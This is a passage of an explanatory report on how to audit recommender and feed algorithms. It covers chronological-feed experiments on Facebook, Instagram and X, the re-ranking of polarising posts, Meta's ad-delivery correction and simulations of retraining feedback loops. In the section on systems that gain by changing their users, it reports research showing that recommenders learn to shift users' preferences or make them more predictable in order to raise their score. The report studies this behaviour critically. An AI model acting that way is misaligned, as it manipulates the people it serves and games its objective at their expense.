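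The objective set for these adverts was to find people likely to apply. When Imana and colleagues instead asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible, the skew shrank but remained significant in seven of nine tests. The advertiser's choice of objective therefore seems to explain only part of the skew. The rest could come from Facebook's own optimisation for engagement or from biased training data, and comparing paired adverts can't separate these two causes.

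Counterfactual bots and donated records, like scripted accounts, can at best isolate the effect of the whole recommender, without showing which part of it is at fault.

Equality bodies have acted on such evidence anyway. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Meta, Facebook's owner, should have monitored its algorithm and adjusted it to prevent gender bias (Dotto, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). According to Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in…*, outside research by the campaign group Global Witness was enough to establish a presumption of indirect discrimination. A French rights watchdog reached a similar conclusion that October, but Meta disputes it (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

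In a 2022 US settlement over housing adverts, Meta agreed to correct uneven delivery directly. Its system compares each group's share of an advert's showings with that group's share of all recent adverts shown to the eligible audience, then adjusts the advertiser's bids to narrow the gap. These adjustments offset whatever made the delivery uneven but don't necessarily remove it.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran identical adverts with and without Meta's correction. The correction made delivery more even but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The settlement also counts showings instead of people, so Meta could meet its targets by showing an advert repeatedly to the same users. The researchers found that splitting the budget between groups reached more people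 in every group than Meta's correction did, at a lower cost.

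## Testing the objective by changing it

To test whether the objective causes a harm, someone has to change the ranking formula and see whether the harm changes too. Audits that use test accounts or viewing records leave the formula as it is.

Many experiments that seem to test the objective switch off the whole recommender and show people posts in chronological order. This removes the ranking weights, but also the model's predictions, the posts from accounts the user does not follow, and most of the hand-written adjustments. In the earlier notation, O, T and D all change at once, so the experiment measures only their combined effect. To test the objective itself, the experimenter has to change only what the system ranks posts for and keep the rest the same.

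### Switching the algorithm off on Facebook and Instagram

The largest test of switching off a ranking algorithm took place around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting users to a chronological feed or the normal one for three months. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) reports samples of 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Meta's researchers took part, but the company could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what to publish.

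People with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms. Their daily use was 37% higher than that of the average monthly user in the US, compared with 73% higher for people with the normal feed. The chronological feed also changed what people saw. The table gives figures from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023).

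| Content | Average share of Facebook feeds | Change with chronological order | Average share of Instagram feeds | Change with chronological order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

None of this produced a significant change in political knowledge, issue polarisation or affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party).

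On Facebook, switching the algorithm off reduced one harm and increased another, so the experiment doesn't show whether the algorithm made feeds worse overall. The lack of an effect on attitudes is also hard to interpret, because two opposite effects could have cancelled out. The project's leaders suggested other explanations: three months may have been too short, the platforms had already existed for many years, and people get political information elsewhere.

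The same project ran narrower experiments. Removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, but people knew less about the news as a result, since reshares carry more trustworthy news than untrustworthy. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment on 23,377 users that cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Neither change had a measurable effect on polarisation. These results are easier to interpret than those of the off-switch test because each experiment changed only one part of the feed, but neither changed how much Facebook's ranking rewarded engagement.

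### A control group that did not stay the same

During the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, even though the changes altered the control group's feed. Using a separate Meta dataset on news links, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% from election day, almost six weeks into the experiment, until the following March.

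Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one (equivalent to the table's figure of 68.8% more in the chronological feed). By a rough calculation, the emergency changes could account for about half of that difference. If they caused the whole 24% drop and applied throughout the experiment, then without them the algorithmic feed would have contained 0.591 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78 times as much untrustworthy content as the chronological feed, or 22% less.

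The true correction could be smaller, because the changes were not in effect during the first weeks of the experiment. It could also be larger if false claims surged after the election and partly hid the effect of the changes. The two teams also defined untrustworthiness differently, with Bagchi and colleagues using ratings of news outlets and Guess and colleagues counting any post by a user with two or more reports.

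The original paper acknowledged that its results might have differed if a different feed had replaced Facebook's ranking algorithm. This answers only part of the objection, because Bagchi and colleagues are concerned with the algorithm itself, which many readers took to be the everyday version. Their objection also makes the result on attitudes less informative, since the control group may have had a milder feed than usual.

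Guess and colleagues registered their plans in advance, but platforms don't do the same for changes to their ranking. Bagchi and colleagues note that a company could temporarily improve its feed if it knows researchers are watching. An auditor who runs such a test therefore needs a dated list of every ranking change made during the test.

### Why switching off can miss a lasting effect

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithm off for some people and on for others. They could do this without X's help because users can choose between the algorithmic "For you" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample contains the 4,965 people who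 completed the final survey.

About three-quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment, and the rest had been using the chronological feed. Within each group, the comparison is between people who switched to the other feed and people who stayed. The table gives the effect of each switch in percentage points.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
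|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's president positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching off are. Switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index that combines all the questions about policy and current events, while switching off moved them 0.02 in the same direction. The comparison for switching off included 3,759 people and the one for switching on only 1,206, so a small sample does not explain the lack of significant effects from switching off. Neither switch affected party identification or affective polarisation.

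Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in the accounts people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had 19.9% more posts from conservatives, 27.4% more from political activists and 58.1% fewer from news organisations. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts.

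An off-switch test can understate an algorithm's effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10% of the posts in someone's chronological feed are conservative. Turning on the algorithm adds 2 percentage points by reordering posts. Over the next few months, the algorithm also introduces the person to new accounts, and following them adds another 6 points, for a total of 18%. If an experimenter then switches the algorithm off, the share falls to 16%, and the experimenter reports an effect of 2 points, although the algorithm caused a rise of 8. The test measures only what the ranking currently adds, given the follows it has already influenced. To measure the whole effect, an auditor has to start with people who have not yet used the algorithm.

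The results in the two directions may also differ because the people who began on the chronological feed had chosen it and may react differently to the same posts. They were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Reweighting the sample to remove these differences did not change the results, but the researchers could not rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger wish for control. The experiment shows that the algorithm changed both follows and opinions, but because follows were not assigned at random, it does not show that the change in follows caused the change in opinions.

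### What an on-off test can't say about the objective

The posts in X's algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, as one would expect from a system that ranks by engagement. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the shift in opinion may be a by-product of this ranking. On his account, the algorithm promotes whatever political content engages people most, and in the US in 2023 that content happened to be conservative.

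If he is right, and if X intends its recommendations to be politically even-handed, the objective is misspecified. But the experiment would have given the same result if X had raised conservative accounts with a hand-written rule, or if its model had overestimated how many replies those accounts would get.

A hand-written rule is a realistic possibility. Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feeds that Milli and colleagues collected in February 2023 and 151 times in the chronological ones, a difference of 1,236. The next most amplified account had a difference of 144. The news site Platformer had alleged that Twitter had added code to boost Musk's posts, which Musk denied. If the allegation was correct, changing the weights on likes and replies would not have removed the boost. Switching off the whole algorithm would have removed it, but also all the algorithm's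 other effects.

### Ranking the same posts for a different goal

An auditor can isolate the effect of the objective more closely by ranking the same posts under two objectives. Milli and colleagues did this when they built a feed from users' stated preferences. They took about twenty posts per person, ten from the ranked feed and ten from the chronological one, and asked whether the person wanted to see posts like each one. They scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and made the new feed from the ten highest-scoring posts.

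In their survey, Twitter's ranking matched what people said they wanted slightly better than chronological order did across all posts, and people rejected about 13% of the posts in both feeds. The ranking did worse on political posts, of which people rejected 22% in the ranked feed and 16% in the chronological one. In the ranked feed, 44% of political posts expressed hostility towards the other side and 62% expressed anger, compared with 37% and 52% in the chronological feed. Judged by what users said they wanted, the case for a misspecified objective is therefore strong for political posts but weak for the rest.

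The feed based on stated preferences was less hostile than Twitter's ranking, but nearly all of the reduction came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and readers saw fewer posts by their opponents.

A small change to the objective seems to avoid much of this trade-off. People said "yes" to almost two-thirds of the posts, so about thirteen of the twenty tied for the ten places. The researchers first broke the ties at random, but when they instead favoured posts without hostility, hostile posts became much less common and own-side posts did not increase. An auditor who had tested only random tie-breaking might have concluded that the trade-off was unavoidable.

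The comparison is limited evidence about a working platform. The new feed could draw on only about twenty posts, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, while a platform chooses from thousands. Nobody used the new feed, so Milli and colleagues could not observe how it would affect people over time.

### Re-ranking a live feed

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to rerank a live feed without the platform's permission. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted X's "For You" feed and sent it to the researchers' server. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The server treated a post as polarising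 if it expressed at least four of these attitudes, and returned the reordered feed about three seconds later.

The experiment ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American users. After three days with their normal feeds, one treatment group spent a week with the polarising posts pushed far down, and another spent the week with extra polarising posts at random places in the feed. Each treatment group had its own control group, whose feeds stayed in X's order.

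Pushing the posts down reduced exposure to them by 91.2% and raised people's warmth towards the other party by 2.11 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Adding posts increased exposure by 23.1% and lowered warmth by 2.48 degrees (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. Both intervals come close to zero, but chance is a less likely explanation because the two parallel experiments moved warmth in opposite directions. People also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling when they saw fewer of the posts, and more when they saw more, but these effects had disappeared by the final survey.

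Only the group shown fewer polarising posts tests a new objective. Its feed kept X's candidates, predictions and filters, and the extension in effect added a large penalty for polarising content to the final score. For the other group, the researchers had no access to X's full set of posts, so they inserted posts from other participants' feeds, which changed the candidates as well as their order.

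*Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?* (Becker, 2025) describes the study, published in *Science* in November 2025, as some of the clearest causal evidence that social media algorithms shape polarisation. The study is clear evidence that moving polarising political posts in people's feeds changes how they feel, but weaker evidence that X's engagement objective put those posts there. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but polarising ones got no more than moderate ones. If the same is true of every reaction that X rewards, the objective favours political posts in general, and something else determines how hostile those posts are.

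Gauthier and colleagues had found no effect on affective polarisation when they switched X's whole algorithm on or off. The re-ranking experiment took place a year later with different people, so the results are not strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that an algorithm can have no overall effect on an outcome even when one part of it could change that outcome. An auditor who finds no effect from switching an algorithm off should not rule out a wrong objective on that basis.

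The experiment also tested a common defence of engagement ranking, that users would leave a gentler platform. It found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, though a larger study might detect a small effect.

### What documents and code add

Researchers outside a company can reorder its feed, but without internal documents they often have to guess what the company was ranking for. In 2018, Facebook began to rank its feed for what it called "meaningful social interactions". Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed documents in 2021 that showed how Facebook weighted these interactions. According to the Wall Street Journal, a like counted for 1 point, an emoji reaction or a simple reshare for 5, and a significant comment for 30. The deployed objective gave a long quarrel as many points as a long conversation, although the stated objective sounds much like an intended goal.

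The documents also showed, according to the Washington Post, that Facebook reduced the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero in 2020, and that its data scientists then found less misinformation and less graphic violence in people's feeds. Changing this one weight came closer to isolating the objective's effect than any test outsiders have managed, but only the company could do it.

Auditors can use published code to decide which reactions to investigate. X's April 2023 release showed that the ranking used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would linger on a post for at least two minutes. People linger on things that upset them as well as things they enjoy, so an auditor could reasonably start with that prediction. If the release also contains the weights, as X's August 2026 release did, the auditor can calculate how much each reaction adds to a score.

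Even then, the code gives the value of a reply but not how many replies the trained model predicts a hostile post will receive. The auditor needs the model and records of what users did to check that prediction, and also needs the training data to explain any error. Without the model and the data, outsiders have to reconstruct the predictions, as Li and Gao did in their simulation, and a reconstruction may not have the same errors as the original.

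### Long-term control groups

Most of the experiments described here lasted between a week and three months, which may be too short for some harms to develop. A long-term control group, or holdout, can run for years. The platform exempts a random set of users from a change to the ranking and compares them with everyone else. Twitter's chronological 1% was one such group. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed that platforms run such experiments routinely and publish the combined results.

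To test the objective, the platform should give the control group the same candidates and newly trained models as everyone else, and hold back only the new weights. If it freezes the whole system for the control group, hundreds of other updates will separate the two groups after a year, and the comparison will again measure the combined effect of many changes. The platform should also assign some people to the control group when they first register. Otherwise the group will consist of people whose follows already reflect the old ranking, the problem that Gauthier and colleagues identified.

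The control group also has to be large if the harm is rare. If a harm affects 1 in 1,000 users a year, a control group of 100,000 would have about 100 cases a year, and chance alone would often move that number by 10 in either direction. A rate 20% higher or lower among everyone else would be barely distinguishable from chance.

A control group of individual users cannot capture effects that spread through a whole society. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials suit outcomes that each person experiences independently, but are poorly suited to outcomes such as a country's polarisation. If a new objective in the main ranking rewards angrier posts, creators will learn to make them, and people in the control group will see them too. Both groups' feeds will become angrier, so the comparison will show little difference. Changing the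 objective for an entire country or language community would capture more of the effect, but the auditor would have only a few units to compare, and they would differ in many other ways.

### When a changed objective shows misspecification

An auditor can infer that an objective is wrong if the harm falls when the platform changes only the ranking formula, the fall is larger than the differences between repeated runs of the same system, and the old model's predictions were accurate for the harmful items. The predictions must be accurate because a new formula can also reduce harm caused by prediction errors without correcting them, as the higher satisfaction weight did for the distressing video. To check the predictions, the auditor can take the harmful videos that the model gave a 50% chance of being finished and see whether people finished about half of them.

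The main source of error is that a new objective needs new predictions, which have errors of their own. The invented figures below show the share of a feed that is harmful under two objectives, each with the model's actual predictions and with perfect ones.

| | Perfect predictions | The model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 18% | 20% |
| Satisfaction | 8% | 14% |

The left-hand column shows the effect of misspecification. Replacing engagement with satisfaction there reduces harm by 10 percentage points. An experiment on the live platform can compare only the right-hand figures, and it would find a fall of 6 points. The fall is smaller because the old model's errors added 2 points of harm and the new model's errors added 6. If the new model's errors had added 12 points, both feeds would have been 20% harmful, and the auditor would have cleared a faulty objective.

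New predictions are likely to be worse than old ones because platforms have far less data for them. Every user constantly produces clicks and viewing times, but few answer surveys or press "show less". Milli and colleagues list this shortage among the obstacles to ranking by stated preferences. Their own feed avoided the problem because they asked people about every post and did not have to predict the answers. In the table, this amounts to comparing the 20% at the top right with the 8% at the bottom left. The difference of 12 points is larger than the misspecification and twice what the platform could achieve with its present model.

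Prediction errors can also make a new objective look better than it is. A satisfaction model with little data might give low scores to every unfamiliar creator. If much of the harmful material came from unfamiliar creators, harm would fall, but the harmless ones would lose exposure too. An auditor with platform access can check for such errors by asking a random sample of users about posts that the new ranking placed high and low, and comparing their answers with the predictions.

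The auditor can also make the comparison fairer by having the platform train a second engagement model on only as many examples as it has survey answers, then rank a feed with it. If 25% of that feed is harmful, compared with 14% of the satisfaction feed, the shortage of data is probably hiding some of the new objective's benefit. The match will not be exact, since some reactions are easier to predict than others from the same number of examples.

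## Testing the training process by simulation and retraining

A feed can become more harmful even if its ranking formula doesn't change, because the platform keeps retraining its model on behaviour that the feed has influenced. To test for this, an auditor has to keep the objective fixed and vary the training. Outsiders can't do that on a live platform, so most of the evidence comes from simulations.

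### How a feed can worsen under a fixed objective

Suppose 30% of viewers finish a distressing video and 30% finish a calm one. The recommender shows each video to ten people. By luck, four finish the distressing one and two finish the calm one, so the retrained model predicts finish rates of 0.40 and 0.20 and from then on shows only the distressing video. After 1,000 more showings, the estimate for that video has settled close to the true 0.30, but the estimate for the calm video is still 0.20 because nobody has seen it since. The recommender still ranks the distressing video first, although the objective gives no reason to prefer it.

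Occasionally showing videos at random, which engineers call exploration, would correct the error. If the calm video had received 50 of the 1,000 showings, about 15 people would have finished it, and its estimate would have risen to 17 ÷ 60, or 0.28.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated this loop for communities of 100 users, each of whom chose one item at every step. The recommender either trained once, after 50 steps of random recommendations, or retrained at every step after the first ten. The researchers measured how much each user's choices overlapped with those of the most similar other user, and compared this with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes. With a single training, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal recommender's level and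 then fell back. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one pushed the overlap above that level, and it kept growing without making users better off. The users who benefited least from the system tended to have the largest excess overlap.

Tastes never changed in this simulation, so changing tastes can't explain the narrowing. But the comparison doesn't fully isolate retraining, because the models that trained once began with five times as much random data and could recommend only items from the first 50 steps.

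Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, rebuilt the simulation from its published description and found the same pattern, using 400 trials per recommender instead of the original ten. Small details missing from the description proved critical, such as whether a new item mixed into a user's list stayed there. The team tried many versions and chose the one whose results came closest to the original, so the agreement is weaker evidence than the number of trials suggests.

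*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) also lets users' tastes change. It models a user's interest in an item as a number, and the chance of a click is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−interest)), which is 50% at an interest of 0 and 73% at 1. For some items, each click raises the interest slightly, and each showing without a click lowers it by the same amount. A user who starts at 1 is more likely to click than not, so their interest tends to rise, which makes clicks more likely and raises it further. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, interest in an item that the system keeps showing will become extreme.

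The researchers then ran several recommenders for 5,000 steps, with 100 items and five shown at a time. A recommender that knew the user's current interests perfectly drove those interests to extremes faster than two learning algorithms that explored, and random selection was slower still, so high accuracy does not prevent this loop. Adding slight noise to the perfect recommender sped up the drift, because it came across items whose appeal grew faster, while larger amounts of noise slowed the drift. A growing catalogue slowed the drift under every recommender. When the catalogue grew fast enough, the exploring algorithms stopped the drift, but the perfect recommender never did.

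### Models too small for minority tastes

Many recommenders represent each user and each item as a list of numbers, multiply the two lists entry by entry, and add up the results to get a score. The length of each list is the model's number of dimensions. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, point out that with one dimension the model can produce only two rankings, the order of popularity and its reverse. With d dimensions and n items, it can produce at most nᵐ different top-K lists, where m is the smaller of K and 2d. For top-ten lists from 1,000 items, a two-dimensional model can produce at most 10¹² of the roughly 10³⁰ possible lists.

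In tests on film ratings, song histories and product reviews, models with few dimensions recommended more popular items. Some pairs of models were almost equally accurate but differed greatly in how much of the catalogue they recommended. An engineer who compared them only on accuracy might well choose the smaller one because it needs less storage.

Ohsaka and Togashi also ran a feedback loop with real records. They hid half of each user's history, trained a model on the rest, and had it recommend 50 items. They then added any recommended items that appeared in the hidden half to the training data for the next round. In the first round on the film data, a model with 64 dimensions did better than models with 128 and 256, so a test of that round alone would have led to the wrong choice. The larger models did better in later rounds because they had gathered more varied data.

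*How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?* (2024) also found that models with fewer dimensions favour popular items more, and that this bias is worst early in training. Stopping training too soon might therefore have a similar effect. Whether the bias increases harm depends on what is popular. If a distressing video is widely popular, a model with few dimensions may recommend it to people who have no interest in it, but the same model may rarely show anyone a niche video about self-harm. The auditor can test whether having too few dimensions adds to the harm by retraining with more of them on the same logs, with the same ranking weights.

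### Runs that differ only by chance

Two copies of a model that differ only in their random choices can disagree about individual items, as Shamir and Lin found at Google, and can also learn different strategies. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) trained a simple agent on a game in which it was supposed to consider only its immediate reward. It learned to do so in two of five runs with the same settings. In the other three, it chose the action that lowered its immediate reward but raised the next one about 80% to 90% of the time.

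If a behaviour appears in a fifth of training runs, a set of five runs would miss it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Auditors should report the spread between runs as well as the average, since a change to the training could make a very bad run more likely while barely moving the average.

### When a system gains by changing its users

A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions or by making users more predictable. Krueger and colleagues built a simulated news site to study the second possibility. In the simulation, putting a topic at the top of the page raised a user's interest in it, and users who liked what they saw visited more often.

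The researchers compared ordinary training with population-based training, using the same measure of success for both. In population-based training, 20 copies of the recommender ran in parallel, and the system regularly replaced the least accurate copies with duplicates of the most accurate. This raised accuracy faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, those trained this way had changed users more than equally accurate ones with ordinary training. This is probably because ordinary training responds only to the error in the current prediction, while repeatedly duplicating the most accurate copies favours those whose earlier recommendations have made users easier to predict.

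Krueger and colleagues conclude that choosing a training algorithm is part of specifying what a system should do. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, attribute the fault to the objective. In their main example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he came to believe them. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his current preferences, and each later one scores +100 because by then he wants them. The total over three steps is +100, so a system that maximises the sum will change his preferences, even though it predicts his reactions perfectly.

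Making the system more short-sighted would protect Bob but does not work in general. Clickbait brings an immediate reward but later reduces users' trust in the platform, so a system that optimizes only for the next step will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. Carroll and colleagues also compared eight objectives that handle changing preferences differently and found flaws in all of them. For instance, judging everything by a person's initial preferences would stop Bob from ever giving up conspiracy theories if he already believed in them. Allowing only actions that every possible version of Bob would approve of would leave the system unable to act.

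Carroll and colleagues rightly classify Bob's case as objective misspecification, because accurate predictions do not protect him. The same is true of the perfect recommender of Jiang and colleagues. Both systems score what people want now and give no weight to how those wants change. The training method still matters because it affects whether a system learns to raise its score by changing what people want. When two platforms use the same objective weights, differences in training can still make one change its users more than the other. An auditor can measure the effects of the objective and the training method by running each method with and without a penalty for changing users.

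An audit should count what the engineers do as part of the training method. A company that keeps whichever version of its recommender has the highest engagement after a month selects versions much as population-based training does, even if each version optimizes only for the next click.

The simulations in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* suggest how much engagement a recommender might lose if it were penalized for shifting users' preferences. A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, and a short-sighted one scored 5.71. But judged by users' original preferences, the items people chose were worth −0.08 from the long-term recommender and 1.99 from the short-sighted one. Adding the penalty raised the long-term recommender's score by users' original preferences to 6.21 but lowered its engagement to 5.28, a loss of about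 30%. A company that ranks by engagement would have little reason to accept that loss voluntarily.

### How to run a counterfactual simulation

An auditor with a platform's logs can estimate what a different training process would have done. The auditor first fits a model of user choice, which predicts what a person with a given history will pick from a given list. The auditor then keeps the ranking weights fixed and changes one thing about the training, such as retraining monthly instead of daily, showing 5% of items at random, or doubling the number of dimensions.

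In each round of the simulation, the recommender produces a list, the choice model picks an item, and the simulation adds that item to the user's history. At set intervals, the recommender retrains on the accumulated histories. The auditor runs the simulation several times with the change and several times without it, then compares the share of harmful items in the feeds.

The result is only as reliable as the choice model, so the auditor has to check that model against records held back from fitting. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* reports such a check. The researchers fitted a model to 7,500 histories of ten choices each and tested it on another 2,500. When they deliberately gave it a wrong assumption about how preferences lead to choices, it predicted the held-back choices less well. If the predictions are poor, the auditor should not go on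 to the simulation.

Good predictions are less conclusive, because the held-back records come from the old recommender and the simulation tests a new one. The researchers could measure this problem because their "real" users were simulated, with known preferences. They gave each recommender a score that combined engagement with how well its choices suited preferences it had not influenced. The fitted model estimated a score of 7.17 for an unpenalised long-term recommender, whose true score was 3.36, and 15.15 for the penalised one, whose true score was 15.52. The model ranked the two correctly but greatly underestimated the harm done by the worse one, perhaps because that recommender took users furthest from anything in the logs.

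A harder check would use a change the platform has already made. The auditor fits the choice model to records from before the change, simulates the months after it, and compares the simulated feeds with what users saw.

### Two simulated years of shopping and listening

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated two years of purchases on Amazon and of listening on the music service Last.fm. The main parameter is the adoption rate, the probability that a user takes an item from the recommender's list of 20 instead of choosing independently. They tried rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Users who choose independently draw on a set in which 40% of the items are popular with everyone, 40% are their own past favourites, and 20% are new to them. The number of items each user takes each day comes from the real records.

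The team trained eight recommenders on the first four months of real data, tuned them on the fifth and tested their accuracy on the sixth. They then simulated 24 months, retraining each recommender at the end of every month. In the first year they retrained on all the interactions so far, and in the second on the initial data and the latest 12 months. They ran every combination five times.

They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all of it. They calculated it for each user and for the whole population, and also measured how much the items consumed by different users overlapped.

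| | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Size after filtering | 1,021 users, 1,448 items | 366 users, 9,254 artists |
| Individual concentration at higher adoption rates | Slightly lower for most recommenders | Much lower for all recommenders |
| Collective concentration at higher adoption rates | Generally higher | Little changed |
| Overlap between users, from no adoption to full adoption | More than doubles for three recommenders | Rises by 15% at most |
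| Individual concentration over the 24 months | Rises at every adoption rate | Rises at every adoption rate |

At the end of the simulation, users who followed recommendations more often generally had more evenly spread consumption. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, had concluded from Amazon data that the feedback loop makes individuals' purchases more diverse. The 2026 paper tracks each group over time and finds that individual diversity falls for all eight recommenders, whatever the adoption rate, so the researchers call the apparent gain in diversity illusory.

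That conclusion goes too far, because individual diversity also falls at an adoption rate of 0, when nobody follows a recommendation. The simulated users narrow their choices without recommendations, probably because 40% of the items they consider when choosing independently are their own past favourites. Measuring the recommender's effect requires comparing users who follow it with users who don't in the same month. On individual diversity, that comparison mostly favours the recommender.

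Part of the fall in diversity may also come from how it is measured. The Gini coefficient here covers only items that a user has already consumed, so a person who buys two products ten times each scores 0, the same as a person who buys twenty products once each. The coefficient can also rise as a history gets longer. For someone who always buys coffee every other time and something new the rest of the time, it is 0.17 after four purchases and 0.45 after forty. If the monthly figures cover each user's whole history so far, as the paper's definition implies, some of the loss of diversity comes from longer histories and not from changed habits.

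The results for the whole population are more worrying. On Amazon, a recommender called SpectralCF raised collective concentration from 0.71 when nobody followed it to 0.95 when everybody did. When the adoption rate rose from 0.2 to 0.8, coffee purchases grew by 36% and electrical outlet purchases fell by 86.4%.

Retraining may not be the main reason concentration rose more with some recommenders than with others. In the accuracy test before the simulation began, SpectralCF recommended only 1.7% of the Amazon items. Two other recommenders covered 4.1% and 7.5%, and the remaining five covered 39% or more. Collective concentration rose most steeply with adoption for the three recommenders with the narrowest coverage, so much of the difference between recommenders was visible before the simulation started. The study didn't run the simulation without retraining, so it can't show how much retraining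 added.

### From simulated users to a live platform

Lucherini, Sun and colleagues, in *Studying the societal impact of recommender systems using simulation*, write that any simulation result is "a statement about a model and not a real platform". The main reason is that researchers have to assume how users behave. In 2026, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, ran a retraining loop in which every user picked at random from a list of 30 recommendations and nearly always rated the pick highly. Unwanted recommendations then enter the training data as often as welcome ones. The simulated users in Chaney and colleagues' study knew on average 98% of an item's value to them before choosing, so they could avoid most bad recommendations. The same recommender could produce a strong feedback loop with one set of users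 and a weak one with the other.

Barlacchi and colleagues used real records to test how accurate their recommenders were, but not to test whether their simulated users behaved like people. They could have tested this too, because they had real purchases for the months they simulated. If the simulated users had bought a very different mix of products from the real users, the choice model would have needed fixing before anyone drew conclusions from it.

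The public datasets are a further limit. Those of Barlacchi and colleagues contain about 1,400 active shoppers and listeners and no labels for harmful material. Earlier recommenders have also influenced public data. Chaney and colleagues note that the widely used MovieLens film ratings come from a site with its own recommender, so algorithms similar to that recommender will probably look better than they should when researchers test them on these data.

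A simulation can still show that a mechanism is possible and suggest which change to try on a real platform. Its results are more trustworthy if they hold under several assumptions about how users choose. If the harmful share rises under one assumption and falls under another, the auditor at least knows what to measure in real users. Lucherini and colleagues add that studies of real platforms have the opposite weakness, because most cover only one moment and miss the feedback loop.

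### Freezing and retraining copies on live traffic

A platform can avoid assuming how users behave by running the comparison on its own users. It makes several copies of the current model, assigns users to them at random, and keeps the weights, filters and rules for choosing candidates the same for everyone. It continues to retrain one copy as usual and freezes another. If the share of harmful content grows only for users of the retrained copy, something about retraining is causing the increase.

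Each retrained copy must learn only from its own users. If the copies share logs, each will learn from behaviour that the others influenced, and the difference between them will shrink. The models that shortlist candidates must be kept separate in the same way. Every retrained copy should also get the same number of records, since a shortage of data could itself change the recommendations.

A frozen model also goes out of date. It has not been trained on this month's videos, so its users may see less harm only because the newest harmful videos have not reached them. To separate this effect from that of the feedback loop, the platform can add a copy that retrains on the usual schedule, but only on the behaviour of the frozen copy's users. This copy is trained on new videos but never on responses to its own recommendations. The invented figures below assume that all the copies started at 10%.

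| Copy | Learns from | Harmful share after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained as usual | Its own users | 16% |
| Twin with a different random seed | Its own users | 15% |
| Retrained without the loop | The frozen copy's users | 12% |
| Frozen | No new data | 11% |

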